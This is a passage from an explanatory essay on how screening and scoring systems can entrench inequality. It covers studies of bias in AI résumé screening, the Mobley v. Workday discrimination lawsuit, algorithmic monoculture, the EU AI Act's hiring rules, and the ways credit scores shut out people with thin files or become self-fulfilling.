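These results are a serious objection to the argument that such software entrenches inequality, which starts from the premise that the software gives a group lower scores. According to the best recent evidence, most current models do not score résumés with Black or female names lower than otherwise identical ones, so the 85 percent figure is out of date as a description of current models.

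But an audit by matched profiles gives applicants equal records, and real applicants' records are often unequal. Denise, the invented calculus student, failed a course because she had no tutor. If she applies for an engineering job, her application will show the failure, and a model that ignores her name will still rank her below someone who had a tutor and passed. No name audit would detect this. Whether it is unfair is debatable, since an employer has a legitimate interest in who knows calculus, but it does let one institution's decision lower her score at the next.

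Social class is harder to test than race because few résumés state it. It shows in unpaid internships, schools, hobbies and polish. Kitahara and Yamaguchi found that job advertisements with phrases such as "seamless cultural fit" and "polished professional style" led six small models to score non-White candidates much lower. Sociologists have linked this kind of language to both class and race. The advertisements were invented and the profiles stated each candidate's race, so the study provides little evidence about class by itself. However, class produced the most consistent gaps in the counselling audit, and no study has shown that résumé screening is different.

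Access to AI could also become a class advantage. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, found that models favored résumés they had written. In simulations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 percent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own. Applicants can get this advantage cheaply with free chatbots, but people with the lowest social status use chatbots less.

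People returning to work after illness, prison or caring for children have employment gaps that could count against them. Guey, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BiasLab*, asked ten models in twelve languages whether candidates with such gaps were as capable as others, and all ten tended to agree that they were. This is weak evidence about screening, because a model's answers about a group may not predict how it treats their résumés. The same ten models also favoured older workers over younger ones, but when Bone and colleagues made ten mostly different models choose between applicants, the models picked older people less often.

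Returners may also have less to put on a résumé. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* reports that in the 2024 embedding study, cutting résumés down to a name and a job title increased biased outcomes by 22.2 percent. The bias in school counselling was also largest when the models had the least information about the pupil.

### Learning from past hires

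An employer can also train its own software on its past hiring decisions, using them as a proxy for ability. The employer can see how well someone did the job only if it hired them, so the training data has the selective labels problem from the start.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, worked out how much bias such software inherits. They used 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each with a score from 4 to 20 from admissions officers, and treated these scores as correct. They then spoiled them on purpose, adding an average of *b* points to men's scores and taking *b* points off women's, and trained a model to predict the spoiled scores. The model had no field for gender. Finally, they compared male and female versions of the same applications. The model's bias towards men was roughly

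*bias with the correct scores* + 2 × *b* × 0.91.

When trained on the correct scores, the model favoured women by 0.64 points. If the officers had overrated men by one point and underrated women by one, the scores would have shifted by 2 points in men's favour. The model would reproduce 0.91 of that shift, a fraction that reflects how clearly the text reveals the applicant's gender, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). It would therefore score a male version of an application about 1.2 points above an otherwise identical female one (2 × 0.91 − 0.64). Deleting names and pronouns often isn't enough to reduce the 0.91 to zero, because other traces of gender remain in the text.

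Amazon's abandoned hiring tool, the usual example, marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". Most people think it learned this from biased past hiring. Isley and colleagues suggest it may instead have used words like "women's" as a stand-in for some fact that mattered for the job, was more common among one gender, and was missing from its data. In that case, even fair past decisions would have produced the same penalty, and the remedy would be better information about applicants.

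Their remedy is to have experts write hundreds of specific criteria, such as relevant courses or work experience, use a language model to score each application on them, and base the final prediction only on those scores. In their tests this narrowed the gaps between groups and also selected stronger students. But if the criteria give credit for an unpaid internship, the method will still favour people who could afford to take one.

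Software can also develop a preference from the results of its own choices, even if it starts with none. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models fill jobs in an imaginary city, from doctor to janitor. In each of 40 rounds, the model picked one of four applicants, each from a different made-up group, and learned at once whether the hire had succeeded. Every applicant had a 90 percent chance of success in every job.

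Wu and colleagues measured how strongly the models sorted groups into different kinds of job. Their scale runs from 0, where each group is spread evenly over the four kinds, to 2, where each group gets only one kind. Random choice scored 0.25 rather than 0 because there were only 40 rounds. People scored 0.84, and the leading models averaged 1.39. Newer and larger models sorted groups more strongly than older ones, although they did better on a standard test of prejudice. Different groups ended up as doctors in different runs, so the sorting came from early chance successes that the models then repeated.

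Repeating a choice that works is sensible when the only goal is successful hires, and in this game it carried no penalty. The models sorted least when the instructions also asked for diversity. But a real company that gave its software the results of earlier hires would start from the people it already employs rather than from chance. The software could then keep choosing people like them without the company ever finding out how the others would have done.

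### The same people rejected by every model

Employers in the 2022 field experiment differed a lot, so an applicant whom one company treated unfairly might have had a fair chance at the next. Bone and colleagues tested whether language models would remove that second chance. They had ten models from different companies choose between pairs of applicants for 76 occupations, and counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the models chose them less than half the time. Random choices would have excluded about 1 percent of applicants.

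The raw versions of the models, before the training that turns them into usable assistants, excluded 5.6 percent, while the finished versions excluded 17.3 percent. Most of the rise was desirable, because the finished models gave more weight to qualifications and so agreed more often about who was stronger, and a weak applicant should lose to a strong one whichever model does the screening.

But the models also shared a bias against older applicants, and eight of the ten became less favourable to them in that final training. The models excluded 20.1 percent of applicants aged 45 to 58 and 14.5 percent of those aged 22 to 35. They tended to favour Black and female applicants, as Gao and colleagues' newer models did, so an audit of race and gender alone would have missed the group that lost most. All ten were fairly small models with downloadable weights, and they judged short profiles, so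 the figures could differ for the largest commercial models or for full résumés.

Agreement between models also makes their mistakes harder to discover. If every model underrates people who change careers late, no employer hires them, so no record shows that they would have done well. The lawsuit against the software company Workday concerns a more direct case, in which many employers use one company's product. Bone and colleagues recommend that regulators measure how often different firms' software rejects the same people, because no employer can see this in its own files.

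## The Workday lawsuit and one screening product used by many employers

Employers use software from Workday, an American company, to collect and sort job applications. Since February 2023 a growing group of applicants has been suing Workday in a federal court in San Francisco, alleging that its screening tools disadvantage applicants who are Black, older, disabled or female. Workday denies this, and no court has found that the tools discriminate. So far the judge, Rita Lin, has ruled on who may sue, under which laws and in how large a group.

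### More than 100 rejections

Derek Mobley, who brought the case, is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and has worked in finance, IT support and customer service. He alleges that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening tools and got none of them. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes some of these applications. He applied to Hewlett Packard for a job whose requirements allegedly matched the work he was already doing there on contract, and was rejected the next month. He applied to the insurer Unum at 12:55 one morning and was rejected at 1:50.

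Mobley alleges that Workday's software recommends whom to accept or reject, and that applicants can't advance without getting past it. He also alleges that it learns from the people a company already employs, and that if an employer tends to turn down some group, the software recommends fewer people from that group. That would be a feedback loop. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2020) describes a similar program that a British medical school built in the 1980s. It learned from old admissions files and marked down women and people from immigrant backgrounds, as the school's staff had done.

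Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools only compare an applicant's qualifications with the employer's requirements, and that it doesn't train them to use or identify race, age or disability. The tools could still discriminate by race or age, because a résumé that lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, and a graduation year of 1995 gives strong clues to both.

A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they seem. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that employers received more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, according to BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). That is about one offer for every 13 applications. If every application had that chance of success, about one person in 2,700 would be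 rejected 100 times in a row. But offers go disproportionately to strong candidates. Someone with a 2 percent chance each time would be rejected 100 times in a row 13 percent of the time, even without discrimination.

Lin compared Mobley's record to more than 100 qualified applicants like him all being rejected by one employer. At that stage she had to take his allegations as true. But one person's 100 applications share a résumé, so anything in it that puts off recruiters would count against him every time, whether a person or software read it. The 1:50 a.m. rejection email suggests that nobody read that application, but it doesn't show whose rule rejected it. The employer might have set the software to turn away everyone without a certain licence.

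### When a software company counts as the employer

American laws against job discrimination cover employers and employment agencies, and Workday argued that it was neither. In July 2024 Lin agreed that it wasn't an employment agency, because Mobley hadn't shown that it finds workers for employers. But the laws also count an employer's agent as an employer, and she held that a company can be an agent if employers hand it a job they traditionally do themselves, such as rejecting applicants.

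Lin tested Workday's position with an imaginary case. A software company sells a tool that it knows will reject everyone from historically Black colleges, but the employers who buy it don't know this. The employers didn't mean to discriminate, so if the law doesn't cover the seller, nobody is liable for intentional discrimination. The EU's Court of Justice had closed a similar gap seven months earlier in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

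This ruling doesn't make ordinary software makers liable for an employer's discrimination. If an employer sorts applicants by birthdate in a spreadsheet and rejects the older ones, the spreadsheet's maker hasn't taken part in the decision. Lin also dismissed the claims that Workday discriminated on purpose, because Mobley had given no facts suggesting that it wanted this result. The remaining claims concern the tools' effects.

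### Fifteen thousand applicants over forty

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over across the country. By then four other people over forty had joined Mobley, saying they had made hundreds of applications through Workday with almost no success. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people who applied from 24 September 2020 onwards and whom Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend.

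The certification's immediate effect was only to let the plaintiffs notify others and invite them to join. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine notes that courts grant this kind of certification almost routinely. Workday objected that 1.1 billion applications had been rejected during the period, so the notice might invite hundreds of millions of people to sue. Lin replied that the scale of the alleged discrimination was no reason to keep people from hearing about the case.

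Workday also said it doesn't recommend anyone. Its Candidate Skills Match feature compares an applicant's skills with the job posting and rates the match for the employer as strong, good, fair or low. Lin thought a "low" rating could count as a refusal to recommend, even if the software can't reject anyone by itself. This fits Wilson and colleagues' screening experiment, in which people formally made every choice but mostly copied the recommendations.

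The rulings of 2026 settled which laws apply:

| When | What Lin decided |
|---|---|
| March | Job applicants, not just employees, can sue over the unintended effects of a practice on older people |
| June | Workday doesn't have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protects it |
| June | The plaintiffs can also sue under California law, because Workday has its headquarters there |
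| July | Workday can't appeal the March ruling until the case is further along |

The March ruling could still be overturned on appeal, since two federal appeals courts elsewhere have held that the age law gives applicants no such claim (HR Dive, 2026). In the same ruling, Lin dismissed the disability claim of a cancer survivor with asthma, who hadn't explained how the software would disadvantage someone with those conditions. The amended complaint alleges that the software picks up career interruptions and patterns of medical leave.

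The privilege ruling, which Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* summarises, may matter most for anyone who wants to know what the software does, because neither the plaintiffs nor the public will see the data from Workday's bias tests. Those tests are probably the most direct evidence of whether the software's scores differ between groups.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked Lin to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November Workday opposed the classes and asked Lin to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined (Bot Mutiny, *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). If she agrees, each of them would have to sue alone. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the great majority of them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data contain no ages, and declined to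 give an opinion on whether the software caused the rejections. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

The missing ages are a problem for a claim about age, though Lin suggested in 2025 that graduation years could serve as a proxy. Workday also argues, less convincingly, that the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that hadn't. Most applications fail everywhere, so even if the software had cut someone's chance of an offer from 8 percent to 4 percent, both kinds of employer would still have mostly rejected or ignored that person. Only a comparison of success rates could show a difference, and it would need far more applications than one person can send.

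### Ten employers and one model

The case matters to the argument about self-fulfilling assessments even if Workday's tools are no more biased than a typical recruiter. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of qualified applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given qualified applicant is 0.2^10, or about one in ten million. If all ten use the same model and get the same answer from it, the chance is 20 percent.

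| How the ten employers screen | Qualified applicants whom all ten reject, per million |
|---|---|
| Each decides independently | Fewer than 1 |
| Five share one model and five decide independently | 64 |
| Each decides separately, but all share a prejudice against a tenth of applicants | About 1,300 |
| All ten share one model | 200,000 |

In the third row, each employer rejects 65 percent of the qualified people in the unlucky tenth and 15 percent of the others, which is still 20 percent overall. So human employers who share a prejudice also shut some people out, though far fewer than employers who share a model do. In every row, the average qualified applicant passes eight of the ten screens, and an audit of any single employer would find the same error rate.

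The second row shows how much a few independent employers help, and it may be closer to Workday's situation than the last row. Workday says that fewer than one in five of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had switched on a disputed feature. It also says that each customer sets up the features itself, and that two companies built them using different data. A score that depends on the job posting will also vary from job to job. Selling one product to 11,500 organisations therefore isn't the same as running one model at all of them. How similar the two are depends on facts the court hasn't yet decided.

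Researchers call the use of the same screening software by many employers algorithmic monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that monoculture can make hiring worse even when the shared software is more accurate than each firm's own recruiters.

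In a simplified example, three people apply to two employers, and only one of the three is good. Each employer hires one person, and chance decides which employer picks first. An employer's own recruiter ranks the good applicant first 50 percent of the time, and the software does 58 percent of the time. When either gets it wrong, the good applicant is equally likely to come second or third. Each employer has a better chance of hiring the good applicant if it uses the software, whatever the other does. But if both use it, one of them hires that person 79 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent if both rely on their recruiters. When the software ranks the good applicant last, both employers miss them, whereas a second recruiter might have corrected the first one's mistake. The loss in this example is small, and it falls on the employers as well as the applicant.

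Evidence from working systems is mostly about other tasks. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) compared how often every system failed the same person with how often that would happen if the systems erred independently, and found that training the systems on the same data reliably made shared failures more common. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial systems on 11 sets of text, images and speech, and found that some people got a wrong result from every available system. When one system improved, the gains went mostly to people whom another system already handled correctly.

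Language models from different companies also seem to make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), by Kim, Garg and colleagues, compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Random wrong answers to a question with four options would match a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar mistakes. An employer that buys from a different supplier may therefore make less independent decisions than it thinks, which fits Bone and colleagues' finding that ten models from different companies often excluded the same applicants.

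A shared model can also benefit applicants. Peng and Garg's *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (2024), a mathematical study of many employers and applicants, found that a common algorithm matches more applicants to their first choice and makes the number of applications a person sends matter less. When employers judge independently, each application is another chance of being accepted, which favours people with time to send hundreds. A single parent who can manage only five might do better with one accurate shared model, but would do much worse if the model were wrong about them.

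### The law on unintended effects

The claims left in Mobley's case rest on the US doctrine of disparate impact. An employer can break the law by using a rule that looks neutral but shuts out one group much more than others, even if nobody intended it. The applicants must first identify the practice and show that it causes the difference. The employer can then defend the practice by showing that it is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicants can still win by pointing to a less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The employer's defence is easier in age claims, where it needs only a reasonable factor other than age. European law has a close equivalent, indirect discrimination.

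The US government has stopped supporting this kind of claim. In 2024 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces these laws, backed Mobley when Workday tried to end the case. On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered the commission and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcing civil rights law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025). A June 2026 Justice Department memo argued against the doctrine on constitutional grounds. Neither the order nor the memo changed the statutes, so applicants can still sue, but without the help of the commission's investigators.

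The legal scholars Kim and Eisler argue in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage* that discrimination law is better suited to decisions made by algorithms than to those made by people. In 2011 the Supreme Court threw out a class action on behalf of about 1.5 million women at Walmart, because thousands of managers had made their own decisions and the women couldn't point to a common practice. An algorithm is a single practice, and anyone with access can run it on a large set of applications, compare the results by group, remove a feature and run it again. They can't do this with a manager. One of Kim and Eisler's main examples is Lin's description of Workday's system as a "unified policy".

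Kim and Eisler attribute the lack of successful lawsuits to victims' limited information. Applicants often don't know that software scored them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler therefore propose letting testers submit fictitious applications, requiring employers to report outcomes by group, and giving regulators a right to audit.

The Workday case supports the point about information, because the bias tests are privileged and the ages are missing. It gives less support to the claim that an algorithm is a single practice, because Workday's main defence is that each customer sets up the features differently. Kim and Eisler also limit their argument to differences between protected groups. If the same model rejects someone at every company because they changed careers late, that person has no claim under this law, however wrong the model is.

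### What the EU will require

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties that apply before anyone sues. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are meant for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates, deciding promotions or dismissals, or monitoring workers. The high-risk category also covers education systems used for admissions, marking, deciding what level of education a person should get, and watching for cheating in exams. A supplier can sometimes avoid the high-risk label if its system does only minor preparatory work, but never if the system profiles people. Workday's argument that employers make the decisions would therefore probably not exempt a tool that rates applicants.

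Suppliers will have to check their training data for bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. Employers and schools will have to keep records, assign trained people to oversee the system, and tell applicants or students that they are using it. Anyone seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's part in it. Public bodies, including state schools, must also assess the risks to people's rights before they first use such a system. Most private employers don't have to, and Kim and Eisler point out that the Act doesn't require regular reports of outcomes by group.

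These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the duties until 2 December 2027 for hiring and education systems. Since February 2025 the Act has banned AI that infers people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

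The Act also addresses feedback loops. If a high-risk system keeps learning after it goes on sale, its supplier must reduce the risk that biased results feed into its later decisions. This rule covers the kind of learning that Mobley alleges. It's less clear that the rule covers a model that stays fixed until analysts retrain it each year on the latest results, like the university's software that scored Denise.

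## Credit scores and people with little or no record

Suppose Denise, the invented calculus student, leaves university and applies for a loan to buy a car, which she needs to get to her new job across the city. She has paid her rent on time for three years but has never had a credit card or a loan. The lender asks a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, for her score. The bureau has no record of her, so the lender turns her down.

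Credit affects economic mobility because few people can pay cash for a home, a degree or the equipment to start a business, and a family often needs a mortgage to move to a better area. Low scores can also cause trouble outside banks, because landlords, insurers and employers use credit scores too (Blattner and Nelson, 2021, *How Costly is Noise?*).

American credit scores estimate how likely a person is to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next two years. VantageScore, one widely used version, runs from 300 to 850. According to *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2025), the calculation uses only what is in the credit file, such as whether the person has paid on time, how much they owe, how close they are to their credit limits and how old their accounts are. The bureaus are not allowed to use race, income, address or age.

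Someone who has never borrowed can't show that they repay loans, and so may be unable to get one. People who get a first loan find it easier to get the next. *Building Credit Histories* (Kovrijnykh, Livshits and Zetlin-Jones, 2026) found that lenders typically raise a borrower's credit limit after the borrower opens a card with another lender, especially if the borrower is new to credit. Denise's case is the plainest form of structural invisibility, since the system has no data on her.

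### How many people have no score

The best-known count of American adults with no credit file comes from *Data Point* (Brevoort, Grimm and Kambara, 2015), a report by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer finance. It estimated that there were 26 million in 2010. That figure was far too high because the bureau's purchased sample left out files that held only deferred student loans, closed accounts or debts in collection, and the researchers counted people with such files as having none. *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate* (Kambara, 2025) gives the new figures.

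| Share of US adults | 2010, first estimate | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit file | 11.0% (25.9 million) | 5.8% (13.5 million) | 2.7% (7.0 million) |
| A file but no score | 8.3% | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| A score | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

The correction halved the estimated number of people without a credit file but hardly changed the estimated number without a score, because most of the people reclassified as having a file had one too thin or too old to score. In 2020 about one adult in eight still had no score.

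The bureau has not yet corrected its figures by race and income. The 2015 report estimated that about 15 percent of Black and Hispanic adults had no credit file, compared with 9 percent of white and Asian adults. It also estimated that almost 30 percent of adults in low-income neighbourhoods had no file and another 15 percent had a file without a score, compared with 4 and 5 percent in upper-income neighbourhoods. Credit files don't record race or income, so the bureau inferred these differences from the make-up of neighbourhoods.

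Bakker and colleagues had better data, linking credit files to census and tax records for more than 25 million people, and found smaller gaps. Among 35-year-olds in 2020, 96 percent of white people and 93 percent of Black and Hispanic people had a score, as did 98 percent of people from the richest fifth of families and 91 percent from the poorest fifth. The data cover only people with Social Security numbers, so they miss some immigrants. Also, by 35 most people have had time to build a file.

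The gaps are much wider among people who have scores. The average score in 2020 was 719 for white adults and 621 for Black adults, and Bakker and colleagues report that most Black adults scored too low for a conventional mortgage. Low scores are a much more common obstacle for Black Americans than missing scores.

### Doubts that a lender never tests

A lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, a problem known as selective labels. An example with invented numbers shows why this matters so much to people like Denise.

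Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, and 200 of them have no credit file. It accepts anyone it thinks has less than a 10 percent chance of defaulting. It guesses that people without files default 20 percent of the time, when the true rate is 8 percent, so it rejects all 200 and accepts the other 800. Over the next year, 40 of the 800 borrowers default. The lender updates its model with these 800 outcomes, but none come from people without files, so its guess of 20 percent doesn't change. The lender sees a default rate of 5 percent and thinks its model works well, even though 184 of the 200 people it rejected would have repaid.

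If the lender had instead guessed 5 percent when the true rate was 20, it would have accepted all 200 applicants, lost money on 40 of them and corrected the guess within a year. A lender can learn from its losses that it was too optimistic, but it can learn that it was too pessimistic only by deliberately lending to some people it doubts.

*Hidden Tails* (2026) describes the 2012 records of LendingClub, an online lender that made loans on 53,367 of 390,644 applications. Borrowers defaulted on 8,644 of those loans, or 16 percent. The records don't show whether the 337,277 rejected applicants would have repaid. If LendingClub had lent to them too, the default rate among all applicants could have been anywhere from 2 percent, if every rejected applicant had repaid, to 89 percent, if none had.

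Lenders usually fill the gap with reject inference, which estimates whether rejected applicants would have repaid, often by extrapolating from accepted ones. This is better than ignoring rejected applicants, but the estimates still rely largely on data about people the lender accepted. Researchers can't easily get round the problem either. As *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) explains, public credit data are snapshots taken under a single fixed acceptance rule, and testing rules that might harm a group would be unethical and could break fair-lending law.

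### Scores that are noisier for some groups

Blattner and Nelson found a partial way round the problem. Using the anonymized credit files of 50 million Americans from 2009 to 2017, they looked at whether people rejected for a mortgage later fell behind on other debts, such as credit cards and car loans. More than 90 percent of applicants had some other debt to check. Among people who did get mortgages, falling behind on these debts was a good predictor of falling behind on the mortgage. The method can't help with someone like Denise, who has no other debts.

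In one study, credit scores were 7 percent less accurate for minority applicants than for others, and 9 percent less accurate for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes. The study measured accuracy by how often a score ranks a person who repays above a person who defaults.

The accuracy gap seems to come mainly from the credit files themselves. Scores ranked people correctly 72 percent of the time when their files held one or two accounts, and 85 percent of the time when they held 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two accounts. Differences in the files, including the number of accounts and past defaults, explained about half of the gap. The scoring model was another possible cause, because it can't use race and learns mostly from white and better-off borrowers. Blattner and Nelson tested this by building their own models from up to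 219 facts in the credit file. Neither training a separate model for each group nor giving the groups equal weight narrowed the gap much.

A noisy score can shut people out even if it is right on average. Suppose a lender accepts anyone with a default risk below 10 percent. In a group of 100 applicants, 40 have a 5 percent risk and 60 have a 30 percent risk, so the average is 20 percent. With a precise score, the 40 safe applicants get loans. With a useless score, the lender knows only the group's average and rejects everyone. (If the average were 8 percent, the lender would accept everyone, so noise helps risky people in groups that look safe.)

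Blattner and Nelson put this idea into a statistical model of mortgage lending and estimated that the noise in scores was 2.2 times greater for minority applicants. If their scores had been as precise as everyone else's, the gap in approval rates would have shrunk by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would have been loans that made economic sense to grant in the first place. The estimate depends on assumptions about how risk and noise vary, and it compares approvals in a single round of lending. But Blattner and Nelson point out that the problem could persist, since people who can't borrow now will have thin files later. They call this "credit score hysteresis".

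Bakker and colleagues found that among people aged 35 to 42 with a credit score of 650, 61 percent of Black borrowers and 47 percent of white borrowers fell at least 90 days behind in the next four years, so the score was too generous to Black borrowers on average. Yet among people who did not fall behind, Black borrowers had started with scores 71 points lower. Both findings are true, as was a similar pair about Wisconsin's dropout scores. Blattner and Nelson's simulations show that noise alone can make a score look too generous to one group if the groups' true default rates differ. Removing the noise would therefore help reliable Black borrowers without removing the average gap.

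### Better prediction, wider gaps

Machine learning can find complicated patterns in a credit file, but it may not solve the problem. In *Predictably Unequal?*, Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues (2022) predicted defaults on American mortgages with both traditional statistics and machine learning, then simulated what lenders would charge. In the simulation, Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely than others to gain from machine learning, and differences in interest rates grew both between and within groups.

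A more accurate model can raise the average price of credit for Black borrowers. Suppose an old model gives 100 white and 100 Black borrowers the same 10 percent risk. A new model also uses recent account openings, and correctly predicts a 15 percent risk for people who opened several accounts recently and 5 percent for the others. If 30 of the white borrowers and 70 of the Black borrowers recently opened several accounts, the average predicted risk becomes 8 percent for the white group and 12 percent for the Black group. The new model is more accurate for both groups, but Black borrowers now pay more on average.

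In a VoxEU column, Fuster and colleagues report that machine learning benefited disadvantaged groups when lenders decided whether to grant a mortgage. Some people who would otherwise have been refused therefore got one, and the harm came from the price of the loans.

Blattner and Nelson also tried machine learning, which left the accuracy gap about as wide. A more complex model can extract more from a file with many records than from one with few, but it can't show a lender whether Denise pays her rent if those payments aren't in her file.

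### When a low score raises the risk

Many people with low scores do get loans, but at higher interest rates. Bakker and colleagues cite average interest rates on new car loans of 6.87 percent for borrowers with scores above 660 and 9.83 percent for those just below. On a $20,000 loan over five years, the difference is $28 a month, or $1,708 in total. Rates on personal loans vary much more, from 12.5–15.5 percent for people scoring 690 to 719 to 28.5–32 percent for people scoring below 629.

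A higher interest rate makes a loan harder to repay, so the rate can cause some of the defaults it is meant to cover. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, uses this as an example. It suggests that a lender might solve the problem by forecasting each person's risk at each interest rate.

For decades it was hard to tell how large this effect was, because people with low scores have usually had money trouble already. Duarte and Fonseca (2026), in *Self-Fulfilling Credit Scores*, found a way to separate the effect of the score from that of the earlier trouble. Each time a person applies for credit, the lender's check on their file can lower their score, but the scoring rules count several checks within 14 days as one. People whose last check came just after the 14 days ended therefore had scores five points lower on average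 than people whose last check came just before, although their credit reports were alike.

The lower score raised the chance of default over the next two years by 3.2 percentage points for people who already had serious black marks on their records, but had no effect on default for people with clean records. In the group with black marks, at least 13 percent of the link between scores and default was self-fulfilling. This is strong evidence that a score can cause what it predicts, although the estimate covers all the consequences of a lower score, including refusals and lower limits, and can't isolate the effect of the interest rate.

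An earlier study by Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Alexander Wirth found a much larger effect, according to its abstract, which Public Citizen reprints in *Study finds credit score changes affect default rate*. They used a March 2020 rule change that moved the scores of similar borrowers on an online lending marketplace, and estimated that a score one standard deviation higher cut defaults over the next year by 76 percent. A standard deviation is probably many times larger than five points, so the two results can't be compared directly. The pandemic also makes that spring an unusual time to study borrowing.

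Duarte and Fonseca's result matters for inequality because Black Americans are more likely than white Americans to have negative marks on their credit reports. According to Bakker and colleagues, 69 percent of Black Americans and 31 percent of white Americans had a payment at least 90 days late on their report by age 25. If the 3.2-point effect is the same for both groups, an extra counted check would raise the default rate by about 2.2 points across all Black 25-year-olds and 1.0 point across all white ones. This is a rough calculation, since Duarte and Fonseca's sample was not made up of 25-year-olds.

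Still, the price of credit probably didn't create the racial gap. Most of the early missed payments were on credit cards, student loans, and phone, medical and similar bills, whose terms depend little on the borrower's score. Income differences over more than a decade explained only 30 percent of the racial gap in repayment, and children who spent longer in counties where people repay their debts were more likely to repay as adults. The gap also stops growing early, though it persists. Black and white average scores were 97 points apart at age 30 and 92 points apart at 60.

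Scoring companies may have little reason to prevent the defaults that their own scores cause. Duarte and Fonseca show that a company would try to limit these defaults if it wanted accurate forecasts. It would not if it wanted its score to separate defaulters from everyone else, because each default that a low score causes makes the separation look better.

Scores can also prevent defaults. *Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2021) describes a field experiment with more than 400,000 student-loan borrowers, in which people who were told they could look up their score made fewer late payments. In Bauer and Gill's game, by contrast, a low prediction made people repay less, but those players couldn't improve their prediction by repaying.

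### Adding rent, bank and other records

The obvious remedy for Denise is to count the bills she already pays. Scoring companies have tried this for years, and the CFPB's 2015 report mentions a trial by FICO, the best-known scoring company, that used utility and phone bills. There is good evidence that data from outside credit records can predict default. In *On the Rise of FinTechs*, Berg, Burg and colleagues studied more than 250,000 cases and found that simple traces people leave when they visit or register on a website predicted default at least as well as a credit bureau's score. The traces were about equally predictive for people the bureau couldn't score. But the study could observe default only for people who had received credit, so selective labels limit this evidence too.

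People like Denise, who pay regularly and have little else on file, gain. Someone with no file who often misses the rent loses less than it seems, at least with lenders who would have refused them anyway, but a landlord or employer may treat a bad score as worse than none. The clearest losers are people with a fair score now and a patchy record of paying household bills.

People who lose out in this way may be more common in poorer groups. The CFPB has found that people in lower-income areas are more likely to get their first credit record through something negative, such as a debt in collection. Bakker and colleagues found that the race and class gaps in repayment nearly disappeared once they controlled for use of payday loans and similar services. Including such borrowing in credit scores might therefore make them more accurate but also lower them for Black borrowers and people from poor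 families. When Blattner and Nelson added payday-loan records to their models, the predictions didn't become any more even across groups.

*The Equilibrium Effects of Asymmetric Information* examines what happens when lenders can no longer see past defaults. People who defaulted may find it easier to borrow, but lenders may charge more to similar people who always paid, because they can't tell the two groups apart. Bakker and colleagues conclude from earlier research that deleting negative records and reporting more kinds of payment both widen access to credit overall but leave large racial gaps.

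A scoring company could add rent payments only when the tenant asks, which would protect people with patchy rent records at first. But if most reliable tenants asked, lenders might start to treat a missing rent record as a bad sign. They would then have a new reason to refuse a tenant who hadn't asked because she wanted to keep her bank records private.

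## How a gap between groups grows or closes over repeated rounds

A gap between groups often doesn't keep widening, even if a low score makes people do worse and their results then lower the next round of scores. The average credit scores of Black and white Americans, for example, are about as far apart at age 60 as at age 30. Whether a gap grows depends on how much getting help, a loan or an interview changes a person's chances, and on how strongly past results affect later decisions.

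### Two equal groups and too few tutors

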